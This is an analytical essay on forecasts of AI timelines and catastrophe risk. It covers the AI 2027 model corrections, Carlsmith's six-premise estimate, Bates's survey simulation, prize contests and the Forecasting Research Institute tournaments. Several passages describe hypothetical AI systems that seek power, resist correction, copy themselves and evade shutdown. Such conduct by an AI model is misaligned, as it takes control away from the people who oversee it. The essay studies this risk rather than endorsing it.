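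### What the authors changed and what they kept

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, and the AI 2027 authors paid titotal $500 under a bounty scheme for finding mistakes. They published their full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, in December 2025.

| Objection | What the authors did |
|---|---|
| The model gives the wrong past speed for AI research | Found and fixed a bug, which moved the median nine months later |
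| Nobody tested other values for the 10% | Made it uncertain in an update of May 2025, but kept the form of the curve |
| The accelerating curve has too much weight | Kept it, and now think 45% was too low |
| Shorter release delays do not support acceleration | Withdrew the argument |
| The RE-Bench curve did not feed the simulation | Clarified the text, then dropped RE-Bench from the next model |
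| The starting horizon has no margin of error | Left it, expecting little effect |
| The website chart is not the model's output | Apologised, and added real simulation runs to the chart |
| Too many inputs rest on judgement | Kept them, and added a disclaimer |

The bug was in the rule for how much AI speeds up algorithmic research. With Lifland's inputs the speed-up rises from 1.1 to 8.5, and the code took the geometric mean of the two, 3.06, as the halfway value. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the parts above 1 and then add 1 back, which gives √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1 = 1.87. The faulty rule also fell below 1 when run backwards, which would mean that AI tools had once made researchers slower. With the rule corrected, the accelerating curve fitted the past much better. The authors admitted that this was partly luck, since they hadn't tested the fit before publishing.

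Lifland had already revised both models in May, mainly on suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. Together, all the corrections moved the median of the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The authors also answered the objection about nanoseconds by arguing that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling. The reply works. For example, if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last and the one that starts at 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, the one that starts at 15 nanoseconds would take 16 years, and getting from there to 15 minutes would take about 160 years. But the reply makes the forecast depend even more on knowing the doubling time at each level of ability, and METR had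 only 11 data points.

Their main argument for acceleration was that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because METR defines a task's length by how long it takes people. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so if such a system is possible, growth must speed up at some point. In an exchange under the critique, titotal replied that the curve takes AI from tasks of a thousand working years to tasks of ten thousand in about five weeks, too soon for new data, computing power or algorithms to explain the improvement.

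The argument from infinity shows that growth must speed up if such a system ever arrives, but not that the acceleration had begun at 15 minutes or that 10% is the right rate. Lifland nearly conceded this. He wrote down how hard he thought successive doublings would be, without looking at what his estimates implied, and found that the published curve was too fast at short horizons. He found no better function that was equally simple, so he kept the curve for the next model with a reduction of about 8% per doubling.

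### Later forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released on the last day of 2025, replaced the two earlier models by combining them. It puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than they did. Much of the change comes from expecting AI to help less with research before that point. Readers had been confusing the models' outputs with the forecasters' own beliefs, so the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) presented the two separately.

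In February 2026 the group graded its own scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures such as benchmark scores, revenue and computing power had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. Counting the fifteen quantitative predictions equally gave a mean of 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, which gave the 65%.

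At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario puts in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At the time of the grading, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The grading is a fair test of the scenario's first year but much weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because a steady trend and an accelerating one stay close together for the first few doublings.

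One new measurement settles little, because the doubling time it implies depends on the starting date. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. The implied doubling time is seven months if counted from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in line with METR's long-run trend, and a little over five if counted from the forecast's publication at the start of April. The authors give four months in a footnote because they count 3.2 months between April and August instead of 4.2.

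### False precision, or a fault that publication exposed

The stated ranges were too wide to be falsely precise. One 80% interval ran from 2025 to 2039, and the interval for Lifland's preferred model extended beyond 2050. The charge is stronger against the group's presentation of the forecast. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and Lifland acknowledged that Alexander and others sometimes cited the length of the supporting research as a reason to take the scenario seriously. Most visitors would not have known that the 10% was a guess or that the chart didn't come from the model.

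In the discussion under titotal's critique, Lifland said he hesitated to add a warning that the model relied on judgement because he feared that readers outside his circle would conclude the model was useless. He wondered whether this was motivated reasoning. The group added the warning later in the year. This is the clearest evidence that the forecast initially had more authority than its basis justified.

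Publishing the model was still useful because anyone could run the code, which let a Reddit user and a physicist working in spare time find problems that the authors had missed. Kokotajlo had also moved his median from 2027 to 2028, partly because of the model, before anyone criticised it. A vaguer claim that AI might soon automate programming could not have been checked in this way. The code was more useful than the forecast date, since nobody could have discovered the curve's behaviour from "August 2027" alone.

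Commentators disagreed over how strictly to judge the forecasts. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of titotal's critique but thought it sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* described setting the chance of acceleration to roughly zero when trying out the code, but still defended acting on imperfect models.

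The critic, titotal, recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and urged people to stop basing life decisions on such models. The authors agreed about robust plans but replied that choices imply a forecast anyway. Going to law school, for example, has benefits that arrive over decades. This is a good argument for having a rough estimate, but it doesn't justify a curve that becomes infinite in 45 months. The authors' better defence is that their other assumptions gave more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 even without the accelerating curve.

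Measurements may not settle the question of the curve soon, because METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls those above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Only the first six of the 16 doublings between 15 minutes and Lifland's ten years fall within that limit.

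## Catastrophe estimates made by multiplying steps

Cotra and the AI Futures Project could start from measurements when they estimated the date of advanced AI. Nobody has a trend to extend for the chance that such AI will destroy humanity or take control from it. Forecasters who want a number for that usually list the events that would have to happen, estimate the chance of each one assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three events, the rule is

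P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

The equation is always true, but critics dispute the numbers forecasters put into it and whether every event on the list has to happen for the catastrophe to occur.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith worried about AI systems that outperform the best people at work that brings power, such as science or strategy, and that make plans with an understanding of what power would let them do. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system whose makers got its goals wrong could have a reason to seize power and, unlike a damaged nuclear plant, to resist people's attempts to correct the problem.

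Carlsmith split the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Carlsmith's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | His own forecast, drawing on Open Philanthropy's research |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Planning is useful, but specialised tools might do most jobs without it |
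| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but look attractive to use | 40% | Training and testing may remove or reveal many of the faults |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures would probably come first and serve as warnings |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | People might still regain control after a trillion-dollar disaster |
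| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | Very likely, though he had not thought about it much |

The result is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051,

or about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that do not fit all the premises. Like other defenders of explicit numbers, he preferred them to a phrase such as "significant risk". But he asked readers to hold the numbers very lightly, and thought he had worded the premises too loosely for a prediction market.

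In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the total to more than 10%, without giving reasons or new values for the premises. Earlier arrival dates alone could not have raised the product that far, because even a first premise of 100% gives only 7.9%. He must have become more worried about a later premise or about routes to catastrophe outside the list, but readers cannot tell which, so they have no specific step to dispute.

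### How far the product moves

If all of Carlsmith's probabilities fall by ten points, their product is 1.6%. If they all rise by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, it is about 13%, eight times as high. Yet nobody could confidently choose 40% over 30% or 50% for how hard it will be to build safe systems decades from now. A ten-point change also matters more on a low step than on a high one. Raising one of the 40% steps to 50% increases the product by a quarter, while raising the last step from 95% to its cap of 100% increases it by a twentieth.

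Carlsmith ran a similar test with low and high values for each premise and got answers from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He gave both ranges in a footnote as a reason not to put much weight on the numbers. That is a good answer to the charge of false precision, but only for readers who see the footnote. The abstract calls the probabilities rough but gives only the 5% estimate and its later revision.

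Errors compound as the number of steps grows. If a forecaster's estimate for every step is 90% of the correct probability, a chain of six steps gives 53% of the correct answer (0.9⁶), and a chain of ten gives 35%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but a generally cautious or alarmed forecaster will tend to err in the same direction at every step.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, also multiplied conditional steps, as Carlsmith had. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* estimated a 0.4% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. This does not contradict Carlsmith's 5%, because it is the chance of a technology arriving, which is a different event.

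Five of their ten steps are technical. Researchers have to invent the algorithms (60%) and a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%). The cost of running AI has to fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one worker (16%), companies have to build cheap and capable robots (60%), and industry has to expand the supply of chips and electricity enormously (46%). The other five are the chances that progress is not derailed by regulation (70%), a delay caused by AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) or economic depression (95%).

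Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated some of these figures. For the running cost, they guessed there was an 80% chance that AGI needs an amount of computation within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, in either direction. They put current hardware about 100,000 times behind the brain in cost and energy efficiency, and expected it to improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years. Combining these estimates gave 16%. For depressions, they assumed one every 200 years, or about a 10% chance in 20 years, and an even chance that a depression would delay AGI past 2043. That gave a 95% chance of avoiding such a delay.

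The geometric mean of the ten probabilities is about 58%, since 0.58¹⁰ is about 0.4%. Ten steps at 80% would give 11%, so a forecaster who is fairly confident about each step will still find the event unlikely. The authors admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They checked whether they had overlooked other routes to AGI or estimated each step without assuming the earlier ones, and believed they had avoided both errors. For instance, they raised their estimate of the risk of war because countries without AGI might lash out at one that was about to have it.

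Their conclusion is more robust than the ten steps make it look. Setting all five derailment steps to 100% raises the estimate from 0.4% to only 1.1%. They included the supply of chips because they took the question to require AGI in use on a large scale, and dropping that step alone gives 0.9%. The estimate is low mainly because of the technical steps, above all the 16% for cost, so that is the first figure to question for anyone who thinks 0.4% is absurd.

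### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each, which makes 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%, according to *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a page on the Alignment Forum, and Trump won the nomination.

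About one in fifty events forecast at 2% should happen, so one surprise does not refute such a forecast. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence of a mistake. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, and Silver did not allow for that in his later stages. He later accepted that his estimate was far too low.

Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main complaint, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that forecasters judge the later stages with their current beliefs instead of the beliefs they would hold after seeing the earlier stages happen. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky advises against the method altogether. His bad example is Kaufman's own estimate of the odds that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities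 did assume the earlier steps, but that he had not made this clear. Readers can't tell from a published 40% whether its author did the conditioning properly, so they have to rely on the explanation next to it.

Carlsmith cited both men and warned that his own estimate could have the same faults. He thought it hard to imagine properly what one would believe after learning that the earlier premises were true. People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the result. He called his figures lower bounds because a catastrophe could happen without some of his premises, for instance if someone built dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity when there was no strong incentive to do so.

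As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. He also reframed the premises to estimate the chance that things would go well, and got about 95%. The agreement between the versions is weak evidence, since he had tried to keep them consistent and was by then used to thinking in six premises. He pointed out that a short list of premises has a drawback too, because it can hide how many separate things have to happen.

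*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that listing alternatives can produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Suppose someone names ten independent ways AI could cause a catastrophe and gives each a 5% chance. The chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. At 1% each, it would be under 10%. Most people would find it hard to say whether an obscure route to disaster deserves 5% or 1%.

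*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the *AI 2027* critic titotal, gives a related example. A man who knows nothing about volcanoes puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because anything lower would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Reluctance to use extreme numbers can therefore make a risk look too small when a forecaster multiplies many steps, and too large when he adds up many routes or estimates the total directly.

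### Putting a range on every step

Alex Bates, a health economist, thought the problem was giving each step a single value. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates 2022) he asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate six steps much like Carlsmith's. His steps assumed that someone had already invented AGI, and one of them excluded catastrophes that people deliberately use it to cause. He borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to explain why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplies the six answers, and repeats this 5,000 times.

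About half of the 5,000 products were below 3%, and around one in twenty were 50% or more. Bates explained that a high answer does not cancel out a low one when the steps are multiplied. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves that unchanged. He concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and gave 1.6% as his best single estimate.

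The 1.6% is a type of average called the geometric mean of odds. Calculating it exactly means converting each of the 5,000 products to odds (20% becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25), multiplying all the odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back into a probability. Bates's computer could not take a root that large, so he used an approximation he considered close enough. When most of the values are small, the geometric mean of odds is well below the simple average. Combining the survey answers in other ways gives several other figures.

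| Calculation from the same survey | Risk |
|---|---|
| Ask people for the whole risk directly and average the answers | 23.2% |
| Average each step using odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Take the simple average of each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Take the simple average of the 5,000 random products | 9.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average using odds | 2.3% |
| Average the 5,000 random products using odds | 1.6% |

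The two results of 9.7% agree because the average of the products equals the product of the averages when the steps vary independently. Putting a range on every step therefore did not change the simple average, and the fall to 1.6% came from using a different type of average.

Readers of the essay objected that decisions should use the simple average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether your chance of winning a prize is 49% or 1%. Your overall chance is 25%, so you should accept a bet that pays $80 if you win the prize and costs $20 if you don't, because it earns $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, and anyone who used that figure would refuse the bet. Bates's own results also rule out 1.6% as the overall probability, because if one possible world in twenty has a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5%.

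Bates answered that any single number loses information, and that his main point was the shape of the distribution. He also had a reasonable case for using the geometric mean of odds, since some forecasting researchers recommend it for pooling several people's opinions about one question. But he described the 5,000 products as worlds we might live in, and the simple average is correct for those.

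A deeper problem is that the spread comes from disagreement between people, which is not the same as uncertainty about the world. One respondent might answer 50% because she thinks the outcome is a matter of luck, and another because he thinks safe AI is either easy or nearly impossible and cannot tell which. The survey treats these answers as identical, although only the second describes the high-risk and low-risk worlds Bates was looking for. The method also assumes that the steps are unrelated, and Bates called it "incredibly brittle" when they are not. After a reader asked about outliers, he left out the lowest tenth of the answers, and the 1.6% figure rose to about 7%.

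Bates's practical advice holds up against most of these criticisms. He recommended that funders spend more on learning whether the risk is high or low. Similarly, if a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year because some electrician may have wired it badly, the owner would do well to find out who did the wiring before buying expensive insurance. Bates singled out the question of whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power, the step on which his self-described expert respondents differed most from the others. His distribution can't show how likely the bad case is, but containment is a good question to study.

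### Thin data and awkward scales

Better averaging doesn't help if the inputs are guesses, and titotal thinks most of them are. He uses terrorism as an example of a threat with unusually good data. A study of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years found that their death tolls follow a regular curve, whereas there is no such curve for AI. Extending the terrorism curve to cover everyone on Earth gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. But the data cover death tolls across three powers of ten and the extension adds seven more, so a slight bend in the curve would change the answer a thousandfold.

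People's estimates also depend on the scale they are asked to use. titotal cites a survey in which members of the public put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2% when asked for a percentage. When the researchers asked for a "1 in X" chance and mentioned examples such as death by lightning, the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. At least one of those answers must be very wrong. This supports splitting the question up, because for a premise such as "people will have strong incentives to build these systems", people would naturally give answers like 50% or 80%, not 1 in 30 million.

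titotal also warns that a well-known thinker's guess can become the respectable middle position, as others adjust their own answers towards it. Carlsmith saw a similar danger in his own case. Most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who were already worried about it, and he had tried to correct for this only "hazily". He also felt that his whole picture was one very specific way things could go, and that such pictures usually turn out wrong. titotal concludes that these estimates are more likely to confuse than to inform. That seems too strong for Carlsmith's report, where the steps and the reasons for them are worth more than the total, but it is a fair description of the total by itself.

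### Paying people to move a number

In 2022, the FTX Future Fund offered prizes for essays that moved any of three probabilities to thresholds set for each.

| Belief | Stated probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI developed by 2070 would lead to catastrophe through loss of control | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| Someone will develop AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Someone will develop AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

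The Future Fund offered $500,000 for published analysis that moved its 15% probability of catastrophe to a set threshold, and $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%. The fund's 15% assumed that AGI had arrived, which explains part of the gap between it and Carlsmith's original estimate. Making the same assumption in his calculation gives 7.9%.

The fund publicly stated its beliefs and offered to pay for arguments in either direction, including ones that would undermine its own reasons for funding AI safety. But its rule for the large prizes treated the probabilities as far more exact than they were. An argument that moved the 15% estimate to 7% would earn half a million dollars, while one that moved it to 8% would not, although nobody could tell a justified 7% from a justified 8%. An essay showing that the 15% had no sound basis, without proposing another number, had no way to meet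 the threshold.

Bates's essay, written for this competition, shows how much could depend on the way simulation results were summarized. If the judges had adopted his 1.6%, the essay would have qualified for the $1.5 million prize. The simple average of the same simulations, 9.7%, was too high to meet even the 7% threshold. Bates thought the distribution mattered much more than the average, but the prize depended on a single figure, and he put the 1.6% in the first paragraph.

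The fund collapsed before the competition finished, and Open Philanthropy (2023) set up a smaller successor with $225,000 for six winners. It asked for new considerations that could influence its views on when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. An essay could qualify by changing either the centre or the shape of a judge's probability distribution, so an essay showing that the judges were overconfident could win without moving their best guess. This rule rewards openness better, though it leaves more to the judges' discretion.

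The contest drew 135 entries, and Open Philanthropy chose Bates's essay as one of the six winners. The paper by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders was also entered but did not win. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft 2023), the organisation also gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the extinction tournament. When readers asked whether the sceptical winners had made the funder less worried, Jason Schukraft replied under the announcement that they had not moved the judges' views "a ton". He explained that the judges had picked the best challenges to their own position, so the winners were naturally more sceptical than the judges.

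## Forecasting tournaments and disagreement about AI risk

Defenders of explicit numbers also expect them to help people find the assumption that divides them and see later whose estimate was closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this by paying people who disagreed about the risk of extinction to argue with one another and then estimate it again.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

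The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some of the experts specialized in particular threats such as AI or nuclear war, and others in existential risk in general. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process meant to reward more than accurate prediction. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts along the way.

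Rewarding accuracy was difficult because forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked until then. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, since feedback on accuracy comes slowly and few early events are reliable proxies for the distant outcome. The institute therefore gave bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and made accurate "intersubjective" forecasts, or predictions of the other participants' answers.

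The AI experts' answers on extinction by 2100 varied widely around their median of 3%. A quarter of them answered 0.25% or less and a quarter answered 12% or more, a 48-fold gap. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them answered 1% or less. At least a quarter of the AI experts were therefore less worried than the typical superforecaster. Statistical error bars on a median don't show this spread. For extinction from all causes, a reader of the results noticed that the upper end of each group's 95% interval was only two to five times the lower end. Those intervals describe how precisely the researchers had estimated the median, and they can be narrow even when the group's members are very unsure.

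According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. Experts and superforecasters were furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI and closest on nuclear war.

The stalemate could have causes other than deep disagreement. A commenter on the announcement put the dropout rate at 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. Former participants recalled slow written exchanges with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and one said they had often waited more than a week for a reply and forgotten the question in the meantime. The experts were also an unusual group, since about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

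The tournament's organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), wrote in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. It would be less puzzling, they wrote, if participants had been looking to confirm their views on questions where they would never be embarrassed by being proved wrong. In support, they reported that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. These findings are suggestive, but someone who sincerely believes that AI will be harmless in 2024 and lethal in 2060 would produce the same pattern of forecasts.

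### The concerned and the sceptical

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how they recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended many of the concerned group.

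The two sides read, forecast and argued for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

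The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptical group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small change came from the arguments. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to notice AI after the release of GPT-4.

Scott Alexander had suggested that many people in the first tournament had never properly encountered the case for AI risk, and that a couple of months discussing it alongside a dozen other topics was too little time to absorb it. The follow-up is fairly good evidence against that explanation, because by the end each side could describe the other's best arguments much as their holders did. The sceptics' arguments included the number of things that would have to go wrong together, the difficulty of killing everybody and the lack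 of real-life examples. The concerned group's arguments included the pace of progress, the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, and the usefulness of power for almost any ambitious goal.

### Questions that might settle it by 2030

The participants then looked for cruxes, meaning events whose outcome would change their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a perfect crux. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both think extinction is about 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and under 1% likely if it does not. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, which Alice thinks is 1% likely and Bob thinks is 44% likely. When they find out in 2030, almost all of their disagreement will disappear.

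The participants and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives each group's median answers for some of these. The researchers asked for the risk if the event happened and calculated the risk if it did not.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk if it happens / if not |
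|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
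| An AI deliberately sways a democratic election by itself | 2% / 0.3% | 20% / 21% | 1% / 0.1% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The question about independent testers was among the best at bringing the sides together, but the researchers expected its answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years passed without one.

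Each side's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the named safety researchers became less worried, the concerned group's estimate would drop to 6%, while the sceptics' would not change. The study's researchers thought the most likely reason was that trusted people change their minds in response to new information. Using other people's judgement in this way is sensible, but it makes a poor test because each group is waiting for people on its own side to change their minds.

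Public debate often focuses on economic growth, compulsory testing of AI systems before release, and AI writing successful apps. Answers to the questions on these topics would not have changed the median estimate in either group. But participants spent only about ten minutes on most of these forecasts, and a badly worded question can make an important topic look irrelevant. Both groups thought it mattered a great deal whether AI systems with different goals would tend to seek power, yet two of the questions written to capture this scored zero.

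A forecaster who was already confident could not consistently expect any single question to change their estimate much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, for example, can think there is at most a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Several surprising answers together might change an estimate more, but the researchers did not ask how participants would respond to combinations. The institute later tried a different way of finding questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and used the interviews to produce 75 questions, chosen for how informative the answers would be.

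### Agreement about AI, disagreement about the century

The groups agreed on some things that outsiders might have expected to divide them. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They also gave similar estimates for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The median was 40% in the concerned group and 30% in the sceptical group.

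Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Events before 2030 could not contradict either starting point, which helps explain why eight weeks of work on such events achieved so little.

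The wording of the question also contributed to the disagreement. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* thought extremely bad outcomes were about five times as likely as extinction and found the emphasis on extinction confusing. Under the project's definition, permanent rule by AI would not count as a catastrophe if a few million people lived on in a working economy. But when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were still 32% and 1%. The ratio between them had shrunk from hundreds to about thirty, but the difference in percentage points was larger than before.

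The numerical forecasts achieved part of what their defenders promise. They showed that the two sides agreed about AI's capabilities by 2100 and disagreed about how quickly power would pass to it, which a debate about whether AI is "dangerous" would probably have missed. One sceptic remarked that a 1% risk was high. The forecasts did not resolve the disagreement, and nothing in the 2023 project suggests that another eight weeks would have done so.

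### What happened when the early questions resolved

The tournament had also asked about the near future so that the Forecasting Research Institute could check whether the more accurate forecasters held different views on extinction. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. This table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

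| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

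The tournament also covered climate technology, where forecasters made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering on their own subjects were almost equally accurate, and the gap between the best and worst groups of participants was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

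Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and such questions favor both rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend rule. This gives some support to Cotra's decision to base a forecast on measured trends, although her largest error was in one of those trends.

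When the institute sorted participants into four groups by short-term accuracy, the groups held similar views on long-term risk, and the correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero. Short-term records therefore gave readers no basis for choosing between the 3% and 0.38% estimates of extinction risk.

The AI questions favour the experts, and they deserve some extra weight because they concern the subject in dispute. But the four results provide little more evidence than one would, since a forecaster who expected slow progress would miss all of them. Faster progress is also uncertain evidence of greater danger. The 2023 sceptics had already accepted that very capable AI would probably arrive this century, and they had said in advance that their estimate of extinction risk would be 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematics problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it did not. Yet one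 of their arguments was that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction, so several years of faster progress than they expected should worry them at least a little.

The institute also proposed intersubjective accuracy, or skill at predicting other participants' answers, as a possible early sign of reliability. The participants who did best on this measure gave lower probabilities of disaster from every source. This is weaker evidence than a record of predicting events, because someone whose opinion is common can do well by assuming that others share it. A commenter under the tournament announcement also pointed out that Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, and the forecasting site Metaculus had both estimated AI risk to be higher than the average superforecaster did. The commenter admitted that this was a tiny sample. The next large batch of tournament questions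 resolves in 2030.

### A panel that keeps answering

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. Asking repeatedly shows who changes their mind and when, whereas the tournament took its main measurements within a few months.

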